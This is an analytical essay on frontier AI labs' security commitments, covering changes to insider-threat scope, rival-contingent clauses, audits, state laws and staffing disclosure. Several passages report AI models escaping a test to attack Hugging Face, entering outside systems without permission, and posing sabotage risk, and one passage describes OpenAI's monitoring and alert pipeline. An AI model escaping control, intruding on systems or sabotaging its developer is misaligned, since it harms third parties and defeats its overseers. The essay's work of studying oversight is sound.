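A security promise costs a company very little until it builds a model dangerous enough to trigger the promise. Its actions then are better evidence of its willingness to spend than anything it wrote beforehand. Since May 2025, Anthropic has narrowed one security commitment, turned another into a recommendation and postponed a goal. All three companies have also tied their protections, in some form, to what their rivals do. A company might make such a change because it understands the threat better, because it wants to be honest about a promise it couldn't keep, or because it decided not to spend what the promise required.

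### The insiders Anthropic took out of scope

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard required the company to protect against attacks by its own employees, as well as by criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. At first Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a government. Anthropic activated the standard for the first time later that month.

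Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider as an employee who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A "basic" insider can do neither. In a hypothetical company with 1,500 employees, 300 of whom can request access, the new wording excludes those 300 from the standard and covers only the other 1,200, who would first have to break in. Skill doesn't affect the classification, so an angry researcher with no particular talent for theft is out of scope if their job involves the weights.

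This is a large exception, because RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop disgruntled employees as well as criminal syndicates. Anthropic never promised to reach SL3, but after May 2025 a reader who assumed that ASL-3 meant roughly the same thing would have been wrong about its protection against insiders.

Anthropic gives two reasons in its changelog. For biological and chemical weapons, it worries about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thinks a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's refusals, is more likely to cause this than a theft. It also thinks the few employees who could steal the weights hardly change the risk. For models that can automate AI research, it worries mainly that the AI will sabotage the company's work, which requires no theft.

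The argument about weapons is weakened by the fact that one thief can supply any number of users. If an employee posted the weights online, anyone could get a copy without safeguards, and Anthropic couldn't fix that the way it can fix a jailbreak. Anthropic may well think its employees are very unlikely to do this, but it doesn't argue that in the changelog.

A critic can also point out that the argument about weapons doesn't depend on anything discovered in the spring of 2025, so Anthropic could have made that argument in October 2024, when it first decided which attackers the standard covered. On this reading, the company was about to need the standard, found that it couldn't show it had met one part, and removed that part.

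Changing a footnote was much cheaper for Anthropic than the alternatives would have been. If a model required the standard and Anthropic couldn't meet it, the company's policy allowed temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as storing the weights on an isolated network. If those weren't possible, Anthropic had to delete the weights. It also had to pause training of any model that was at least as capable.

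Some evidence suggests that Anthropic believed its own argument, though the argument may also have been convenient. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends security measures to the whole industry for models with this level of biological and chemical capability. Its examples for weight theft extend only to "precautions against opportunistic theft", a lower bar than stopping organised criminals. So it doesn't ask its rivals to meet the requirement it dropped for itself.

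The change may not have saved much money either. Anthropic's October 2024 security plans included simulated insider attacks, an insider-threat programme and a requirement that a colleague approve any access to the weights. That requirement mainly restrains people who can request access, the same people Anthropic later excluded. In version 2.2, the company also promised to keep strengthening its protections against insiders.

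Anthropic probably escaped the burden of proof. To activate ASL-3 under the old wording, it would have had to argue that its weights were "highly protected" against most of its own researchers, which is much harder than running some controls on them. The change therefore looks like a response to both threat analysis and practical burdens, mainly delay. Anthropic did record the change publicly, but its website calls it "a minor revision", which understates an exception for everyone who works with the weights.

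### Security that Anthropic now recommends to the industry

Version 2.2 also contained a more expensive commitment. If a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress, Anthropic required at least an "ASL-4 Security Standard", which would protect the weights against states. Anthropic hadn't written this standard but believed the safeguards in its policy were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

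Nine months later, in version 3.0, Anthropic withdrew the requirement. The policy now has a table with one column for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" appears only in the industry column, for models that could substitute for the world's few leading weapons specialists and models that automate AI research. Anthropic's own security plans are protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for the first group, and mostly research projects and closer monitoring for the second.

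Anthropic's recommendations for the industry also cover the excluded insiders. Once models can automate AI research, Anthropic thinks developers should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's reason is a collective-action problem. The danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so one company that pauses to build better protections achieves little if the others carry on. It falls behind, the least careful developer sets the pace, and it may lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

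A calculation with invented numbers shows how this works for theft. Suppose three developers have equally dangerous models, and a hostile state has a 30% chance of stealing each one in a given year. If the three thefts are independent, the chance that the state gets at least one model is:

1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 66%

If one developer spends heavily and cuts its own risk to 5%, the chance that at least one of the three is breached falls only to 53%. If all three do the same, it falls to 14%. The lone developer gets even less for its money if the attacking state picks the easiest target.

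The collective-action argument is much weaker when one company is ahead. If only one developer has the dangerous model, cutting its risk from 30% to 5% cuts the world's risk by the same amount. Anthropic accepts this, and promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. A company also has commercial reasons to guard its weights, so the collective-action problem is a better excuse for not pausing development than for not spending on security.

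Anthropic also argues that the highest protections may be impossible for one company. Its post on the rewrite gives the example of SL5, which RAND judges "currently not possible". But the industry column lists SL4, which RAND considers very demanding, not impossible. The SL5 example shows that the old approach would eventually have become unworkable, not that Anthropic is unable to reach SL4.

GovAI concluded that Anthropic had weakened its future security commitments while leaving its existing protections in place. It thinks the collective-action problem is real, and it viewed the rewritten commitments more favorably after reading them closely. The old commitments were already conditional because a footnote contained an escape clause. GovAI describes the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong protections that it could lower if competitors did less, and it now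 starts from weaker ones that it raises if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

Whether state-level protection is the default matters a great deal for a budget. Under the old arrangement, a head of security could tell the finance department that it was the plan unless something went wrong elsewhere. Now Anthropic is committed to it only after someone shows that a condition has been met.

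GovAI worries that other companies may treat the rewrite as permission to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything in return. It also argues that Anthropic should push harder for regulation that would impose the cost on everyone if it really thinks the problem is collective.

Anthropic's commitment on its existing protections has also become slightly weaker. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to show that it was highly protected against most attackers. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it hopes and expects its current protections to remain sufficient, but can't assure a particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. The new wording is more honest about how attackers can change, but it no longer commits Anthropic to a particular level of protection, only to the controls themselves.

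This is arguably the most candid of Anthropic's changes. The company says that the higher requirements would be very hard to meet alone, and that it could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 loosely but chose not to. Cost can still explain the change, because Anthropic was largely being candid about the cost.

### Costs Anthropic accepted anyway

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who had criticised Anthropic over a draft bill it shared with Congress, complained that the rewrite, version 3, abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the sacrifices were substantial, though he thinks circumstances left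 Anthropic little choice in several cases. The list shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue, but none of the sacrifices directly concerns protecting model weights.

Anthropic's training delay that same autumn is better evidence. CNA's *Anthropic discloses month-long training pause, AI security breaches in IPO filing* reports that the company delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, by more than a month, partly to strengthen its protection against the theft of weights. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in November Amodei described a delay of at least six weeks for security and alignment work, which may be the same delay or an extension of it. He said no incident had prompted it. He also pointed out that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so a six-week delay is a real sacrifice.

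Anthropic weakened its written security commitments in February and, within the year, delayed its most important project partly for security reasons. Its policy requires a delay only under certain conditions, such as a clear lead over competitors or strong evidence that they all have good safety measures. If none of those conditions applied, Anthropic made a large sacrifice that it had never promised to make. This makes it harder to infer spending from commitments.

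The culture behind the policy matters more than the wording. But Anthropic chose the timing, length and purpose of the delay, and could have chosen not to delay at all. The second point matters more to an outsider who wants to know what Anthropic will do next time.

### The postponed Roadmap goal

The Roadmap gives outsiders a rare view of a shortage at Anthropic. One of its goals covers two "moonshot" projects to defend against the best-resourced attackers. The first is on provable inference, roughly a way to verify that an output came from running a particular model. The second is a mock-up of a highly secure research environment.

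Anthropic launched the projects in April 2026, and their first phase was due on 15 May. On 5 May, the company moved the date to 30 September, a delay of 138 days. It said it had decided to "focus the relevant resources" on another Roadmap goal, a broad programme of security improvements due by July 2027. It expected this to make the company safer than its original priorities would have.

The statement implies that the two goals needed some of the same resources and that Anthropic didn't have enough for both. It was probably short of people who know its systems well enough to redesign their security. A company with too few of these people can face the same choice even if its security budget is unlimited.

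"Relevant resources" could mean two senior engineers or a whole department, and might include computing power or executives' attention. The resources moved from one security goal to another, so the postponement isn't evidence that Anthropic cut its security spending. The choice may also have been right, since specialised defences against foreign intelligence services do little good if a criminal can get in through an old laptop.

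Anthropic had also become less optimistic about the research itself. After early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. Version 2.2 of its policy had given storing the weights on an isolated network as an example of a measure that was "faster or simpler to implement". Storing the weights this way is presumably much easier than having hundreds of researchers work with the model on such a network every day, but the later statement suggests that at least one ambitious protection turned out to be harder than the company had hoped.

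In the Roadmap, Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious just because it can't achieve it. Anthropic technically followed this rule, because it kept the goal and gave a reason for moving the date. But when it postponed one project because another needed the same people, it came quite close to saying that it couldn't do both. The rule would be stricter if Anthropic had to say how many people each goal needed.

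On the same day, Anthropic decided not to set a new goal on data retention. It was already working on a major project in that area and thought its internal processes would provide enough pressure without a public date. That may be true, but Anthropic created the Roadmap partly because it thought public goals would help force it to finish such work.

Anthropic does seem to take its roadmap dates seriously, since it met its goal on testing safeguards against misuse almost three months early. It remains unclear whether it met either of the new target dates for its moonshot projects, 15 and 30 September. By November, the Frontier Red Team's page listed an article called "Progress on provable inference for large language models", so work on one project had produced something to publish, but this doesn't show that the project was finished. If Anthropic missed a date, its next Risk Report should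 disclose it.

Anthropic postponed the work more because it was short of security staff than because it had changed its mind about the threat, and it deserves credit for disclosing the delay. Most companies move security engineers between projects without telling anyone. But the promise was also the easiest kind to postpone, since Anthropic had said from the start that Roadmap goals weren't hard commitments.

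### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Each of the three companies has written competitors into its framework:

| Framework | What has to happen | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe | May loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections, and poses a serious risk | May lower its required protections, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
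| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant competitors have strong safety measures | Must delay until it can make a strong safety argument, or until it matches those competitors |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Another developer releases or develops a High or Critical model without comparable protections | May lower its own protections in that area, under four conditions |
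| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) | Other developers apply weaker security to similar models | May accept less than its recommended level if it judges the protection adequate |

OpenAI's conditions for adjusting its requirements are fairly strict. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, it must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's and share information to show that they are. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarised the clause as "we may adjust our requirements", a line that drew criticism. Fortune's (2025) account of the objections cited Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI.

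The clause has a sensible argument behind it. If a competitor puts an equally dangerous model online for anyone to download, criminals have no need to steal OpenAI's, and spending heavily to protect it would make the public little safer. But the condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the competitor is very easy to meet when the competitor has no protection at all, so whether OpenAI can use the clause depends almost entirely on its own judgement that overall risk won't rise.

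The clause is also harder to use for security than for misuse. Anyone can test whether a competitor's model refuses to help with a biological weapon, but very few people know how the competitor guards its weights. Without a leak, OpenAI would struggle to confirm rigorously that another company's security was worse than its own. Outsiders would similarly struggle to check a claim by Google DeepMind that its security matched everyone else's.

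OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers rivals whenever it judges whether protections are sufficient. One factor is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from other companies' models that have already crossed the threshold. The four conditions don't apply to this factor, so a competitor with weak protections could influence an ordinary decision without OpenAI invoking the clause that requires a public announcement.

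Anthropic's current clauses raise its protections instead of lowering them, but from the lower starting point that GovAI describes. In one clause, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match a competitor's significantly better protection if it can do so at a comparable or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do this. Google, for example, might add a protection cheaply using its existing infrastructure, and Anthropic wouldn't have to match it if that meant building everything from scratch.

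All these clauses make a published standard less informative about future spending, because a company can't firmly budget for a security level that applies only if rivals also adopt it. The clauses do reflect a real feature of the threat, and it is better for companies to publish them than to make the same calculation in private. But a company that wants to avoid an expensive protection will rarely have trouble finding a competitor that does less.

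OpenAI's security commitments became expensive in the summer of 2026, but the company did not publicly invoke its clause. It had promised in its framework to halt development of a Critical model until it had written a security standard for that level, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August it found that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, a longer hold on its largest planned training run, and new isolation requirements for research systems. The company said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

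OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical. It set out stronger safeguards but still linked to the April 2025 framework, so OpenAI had apparently not made the update it expected to make first. OpenAI had also let some Astra training continue in August under the new controls, while many other tasks remained paused. The company clearly gave up a lot for security that summer. Whether it kept its promise depends on whether controls written during the problem count as the missing standard.

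## What outside checks can and cannot confirm

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let outsiders check their safety and security work, and several governments now regulate what AI developers publish about it. These checks can make a company's security claims more credible, but hardly any would show the public how many people protect the models or how much the company spends on protecting them.

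### Audits in the companies' own frameworks

| Check | Who examines what | Who sees the result | Would it reveal staff or spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audits, Anthropic version 2.2 (no longer in force) | Auditors, some of them independent, test the security programme | Anthropic's management | Perhaps, but only to management |
| Procedural review, Anthropic version 3.4 | A third party checks, about once a year, whether Anthropic followed its main procedures | Anthropic, which doesn't promise to publish it | Very unlikely |
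| External review of Risk Reports, Anthropic version 3.4 | Outside experts assess a nearly complete copy of the report | The public, apart from confidential details | Only if the report covers them |
| Security audits, OpenAI version 2 | Outside auditors validate the security controls | OpenAI, which promises a public summary | Only if OpenAI includes them |

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to develop plans to audit its security programme and share the findings with management. It expected the audit to include independent checks of its threat analysis, simulated attacks by well-known specialists, and "a sampling-based audit of the operating effectiveness of the defined controls". The same standard included an estimate that 5 to 10% of employees would work on security, so a thorough auditor might have counted them, but the count would have gone to the managers who set the security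 budget.

An auditor might sample 25 of the year's requests for access to model weights and check that a colleague of the requester approved each one. If 2% of all requests had skipped approval, the auditor would have about a 60% chance (0.98^25) of finding none of them. With a sample of 100, the chance would be about 13%. A clean result from a small sample is therefore weak evidence that nobody gets around the approval system. It also doesn't show whether the approvers had time to read what they approved.

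The procedural review is narrower still, and Anthropic could pass it with far too small a security team. Anthropic has promised this review since at least May 2025 but had listed no completed review in its log of policy updates by late May 2026. It may have commissioned one privately.

External reviews of Risk Reports could reveal more, but Anthropic rarely has to hold one. Version 3.4 requires a review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust didn't request one for the August 2026 report and thinks it should next time.

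When a review takes place, the reviewer receives the report with only legally necessary redactions and has 30 days to comment publicly. One question for the reviewer is whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks. A reviewer could answer that it doesn't, because nobody can judge the security measures without knowing who runs them.

However, the terms make this answer less likely. Anthropic looks for reviewers who have tested AI models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and doesn't mention experience in information security. Reviewers must also keep confidential any proprietary details "such as model architecture, cost, or size". "Cost" most naturally means the cost of a model, but these are only examples, so Anthropic could argue that a security budget is confidential too.

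OpenAI's audits are more relevant because they cover security directly. The company has promised to publish "key metrics", but it decides which ones to include. A vacancy rate or the number of alerts per analyst would be very useful. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes that "independent assessments validate effectiveness", without reporting any results.

### What the published reviews covered

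METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, but their subject is the danger from the AI itself:

- METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that two of its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage.
- METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) did the same for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It found the evidence generally clear but thought some further analysis would help.
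- METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had called this risk very low, and METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

Outsiders can't infer anything about the size of Anthropic's security team from these reviews, but the reviews show that METR will disagree with Anthropic in public. They may also influence Anthropic's reports, since METR (2026) published an updated review of the research section and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. If METR complained that a report left out security staffing, Anthropic might add it.

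METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* extended this kind of work to Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic. It assessed the risk of AI agents inside the companies starting to run without permission. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. A reviewer who checked a confidential security headcount could publish the same kind of statement.

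### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights, including from its own staff, and how its internal governance makes sure it follows these practices. The law doesn't require a headcount or a budget.

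SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk or follows its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This gives security promises some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to be vague. If a company claimed that 7% of its staff worked on security, a former employee could show that the figure was wrong. A claim that the company allocates resources "effectively" would be nearly impossible to disprove, so a cautious lawyer would prefer that wording.

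The penalty is also small compared with a security payroll. At the $500,000 per person assumed earlier, 150 security staff cost $75 million a year. A company tempted to save half of that would probably worry more about losing customers than about the fine.

The legal duty to follow a framework also depends on which document the company has published to comply with the law. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework, so the duty probably doesn't extend to the more ambitious promises in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is broader and might still cover them.

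Companies also send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund write for GovAI that Anthropic's Risk Reports appear broadly consistent with what these summaries and the equivalent European reports should contain. If so, regulators may not learn much about staffing from the documents they receive either.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with resources more directly. Companies that sign the code, as all three have, can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must set a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to withstand. Their management bodies must also monitor whether the people responsible for managing the most serious risks have appropriate resources, including staff, money and computing power.

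The code requires companies to provide these resources but doesn't require them to disclose the details publicly. The EU's AI Office receives fuller documents than the public does, and the reports on individual models should include outside security reviews where confidentiality agreements allow. An official therefore has good grounds to ask how large a security team is, but the answer may never become public.

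OpenAI's corporate structure could make even that answer hard to interpret. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees these risks for EU purposes, but many of the engineers who protect the weights presumably work for other parts of the group, so the Irish directors would depend on their American colleagues to tell them whether the team was big enough.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, closely resembles California's law. The act requires developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents quickly, but not to disclose staffing figures. An incident report might reveal understaffing if, for example, it showed that nobody had looked at an alert for three days, but the incident might already have caused harm by then.

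Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. How much these reveal about security resources will depend on what the auditors have to judge. If they only check whether a company followed its own framework, and the company promised "sufficient resources" in it, they may be able to confirm little more than that someone considered whether resources were sufficient. They could reach a much firmer conclusion if the company had promised to keep 5% of its staff in security, so companies with vague frameworks would have easier audits.

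### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the auditors' reports. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not name the auditors or set detailed standards for them.

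The accord may not cover the theft of model weights. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the controls as ways to monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to stop the models from hacking other systems. An auditor could examine all of these controls without checking how the company protects its weights from human thieves.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance services, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair when each company can pick its own evaluator. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine. Its policy also requires the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve anyone who formally reviews a Risk Report.

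Anthropic and OpenAI had already gone further than the accord. Earlier in September, Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive this access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit focused on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

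According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. METR is so far the only evaluator at the top level.

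Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed. Security headcount isn't among the reported categories, so METR could probably publish that number. That would make its terms much better than the confidentiality terms for ordinary reviewers. But METR is mainly interested in the risk from AI models, and it may never ask about the security payroll.

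In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security specialist Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the material. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security is much more enthusiastic and hopes other developers will copy the arrangement.

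Krell is probably right about security controls. If a company had 150 security staff, each of the six evaluators, even with no other duties, would have to follow the work of 25 people. But six people could easily check a headcount if they had the staff list, the job descriptions and a few days to decide which jobs count as security.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. On 16 November it signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention the earlier pledge. Mowshowitz hopes this first phase will lead to fuller access.

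### Whether a control exists, works and has enough staff

An auditor can confirm that a security control exists, or even that it works, without confirming that enough people run it. Suppose a company promises to investigate every alert about unusual access to its model weights within 24 hours. An auditor can confirm that the control exists by looking at the software and the written procedure, and that it works by sampling old alerts, checking that someone closed each one in time, and perhaps setting off a fake one. General certificates such as SOC 2 rely on this kind of evidence.

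To judge staffing, the auditor has to compare the number of people with the amount of work. If there are 600 alerts a week and each takes 20 minutes to investigate properly, the work takes 200 hours. If each person has 32 working hours a week after leave and training, that requires 6.25 people. A team of three would have less than 10 minutes for each alert. They could still close every alert on time by skimming, and the auditor might find no problems in a sample of closed alerts.

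A team that copes in a normal week may also be far too small during an attack. If the number of alerts tripled, proper investigations would take 600 hours, the work of about 19 people. It would be unreasonable to expect a company to employ 19 people all year for one bad week, so the auditor would have to decide how much spare capacity the company should have, and whether software or outside contractors could provide it.

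Two good auditors could disagree about this judgement, which may be one reason why auditors tend to check only whether controls exist and work. But an auditor could still publish something useful, such as "the team can properly investigate twice the usual number of alerts". Outsiders would learn more about security from that than from a total headcount, and it wouldn't reveal how many people work there.

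**Anthropic rewrote its RSP**, a 2024 critique of Anthropic's policy, complained that the policy's procedures amounted to little more than the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer deciding. It suggested strong third-party auditing as a more ambitious approach. For staffing, the auditor would have to be able to say that the team was too small, not just that the company had followed its procedures.

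### Would a headcount or budget help an attacker?

Anthropic says it keeps some information about its safety work secret because it would help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". When it published its planned security controls in October 2024, it kept the descriptions general to protect "sensitive security details". A commenter on *Anthropic Reflections on Our Responsible Scaling Policy* mentions that someone also has to spend time reviewing internal documents before they are shared, and that critics may seize on a misreading.

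These are good reasons to withhold a lot of information. A thief could use a list of the people who can approve access to the weights, or of the laptops that are behind on updates. But knowing that a company has 150 security staff doesn't help a thief choose between bribing an engineer and attacking a supplier. An attacker can probably get a rough figure from job adverts and professional networking sites anyway.

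A total could do more harm by helping attackers choose which company to attack. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of success against one company, 20% against another and 30% against a third. Picking at random gives an average chance of 20%, and always picking the weakest gives 30%. Published headcounts would help the thief only by identifying the weakest company, and they are a poor guide to that. If a thief using them picked the weakest company half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, the average would rise to 22.5%.

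Publication might also embarrass the weakest company into hiring security staff. If that reduced the thief's chance of success there from 30% to 20%, even a thief who knew which company was weakest would do no better than the one who picked at random. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that the harm from publishing a total is small and that better security could outweigh it.

Companies in other industries have published such totals. In April 2019 Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told shareholders that the bank spent nearly $600 million a year on cybersecurity and had more than 3,000 employees working on it in some way. The bank is one of the world's most attractive targets for thieves and evidently thought the risk of disclosure acceptable, though this doesn't prove that the disclosure was harmless.

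The security argument against disclosure is much stronger for detailed breakdowns. If a company reported that two people worked on insider threats, that would help an attacker, and a reported drop from eight to two would help even more. A budget listed by supplier would reveal which products the company relies on. Reporting only a yearly total, rounded to the nearest 50 people or $25 million, avoids most of these problems.

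Commercial sensitivity may better explain why developers don't publish these figures. A low figure could embarrass a company if a rival's were higher, as could a high one if the company later suffered a theft. Another commenter in the same discussion could imagine a company publishing what Anthropic had published while running "a weak/fake system", and an unaudited total wouldn't rule that out either. A company that published a total would have to say which jobs it included and let an outsider check it.

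## What the companies disclosed about resources after the 2026 incidents

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found three incidents of its own models entering outside systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a similar case. When Anthropic and OpenAI explained what they were changing, they released a few figures on staffing and computing power. Their safety frameworks don't include such figures.

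Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an August news article, names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as the companies with recent incidents. Google DeepMind may have run fewer tests of this kind or noticed fewer incidents, so its absence from the list doesn't show that its security was better staffed. A figure for reassigned engineers would also be harder to interpret for Google DeepMind, because it shares security staff with the rest of Google.

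### The engineers Anthropic moved

Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also temporarily moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

Anthropic began seconding the engineers in early April, months before it discovered any of the July incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company "is seconding" them, which could make the secondment look like a response to the incidents. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

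Anthropic's post doesn't give its total headcount, so any estimate of the share of staff it moved depends on an assumed company size. The 150 engineers would be 10% of a company of 1,500, 5% of a company of 3,000 and 3% of a company of 5,000.

Even with an exact total, that share would not be the share of staff who work on security, because the engineers joined a security team of unknown size. Adding 150 people would have quadrupled a team of 50 but increased a team of 300 by half. Some of the 150 also went to privacy or to reliability, which is mostly about keeping services running. Fortune (2026) incorrectly described all 150 as moving to "security work". They were product engineers on loan, who could rebuild an internal service but probably couldn't replace specialists in catching intruders.

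If the loan of 150 people lasted three months, it supplied 37.5 person-years of work, worth about $19 million at the $500,000 a year per person assumed earlier. Permanently employing another 150 people would cost $75 million a year. Anthropic may have lost more than either amount by not building other features.

Anthropic's reason for the move is more informative about its resourcing than the number is. The company had concluded that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses", because its Mythos model was attractive to well-resourced attackers, its staff were using far more autonomous agents, and it was adding infrastructure quickly. Security therefore had to grow with the company rather than stay at a fixed capacity. Less than two months earlier, Anthropic had deleted from its policy the estimate that 5 to 10% of employees would work on security. Under that estimate, the number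 of security staff would at least have grown with the company.

The extra engineers apparently didn't end the shortage of specialists either. In May, while the effort was under way, Anthropic postponed its research on stopping the best-resourced attackers.

The effort reduced the number of Anthropic accounts with standing, or permanent, access to systems that contain model weights or customer data. Anthropic's non-binding plan of October 2024 had described temporary access to weights. The removals in 2026 suggest that the plan was not yet fully in place, though the removed accounts may have reached only customer data.

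### What OpenAI's 20% is a percentage of

In its post of 18 August, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine what the model has done.

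The percentage is easy to misread as a share of total computing capacity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called it "a fifth of the machine". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* defined it correctly but in the next sentence described dedicating a fifth of a computing cluster to monitoring. Even if a cluster ran only inference and the monitoring of that inference, 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of inference would take up a sixth of the total (20 ÷ 120).

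The cost in money depends on how much inference OpenAI monitors, which it doesn't disclose. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing before it adds any monitoring:

| Share of computing that is monitored inference | Cost of that inference | Cost of monitoring at 20% | Increase in the computing bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million | $20 million | 0.2% |
| 10% | $1 billion | $200 million | 2% |
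| 50% | $5 billion | $1 billion | 10% |

OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. It also requires it when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, use tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The monitored work could be a large or small part of OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI says the overhead varies a lot between workloads.

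The figure still shows that an estimate based on staff could miss much of the cost. In the middle row, the monitoring costs as much as 400 people at $500,000 each. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most security work soon, which would make headcounts less informative.

OpenAI still needs people to act on the most serious alerts. The system pages its safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In its April 2025 security standard, OpenAI set no measurable target of this kind and promised only to have staff on call at all hours.

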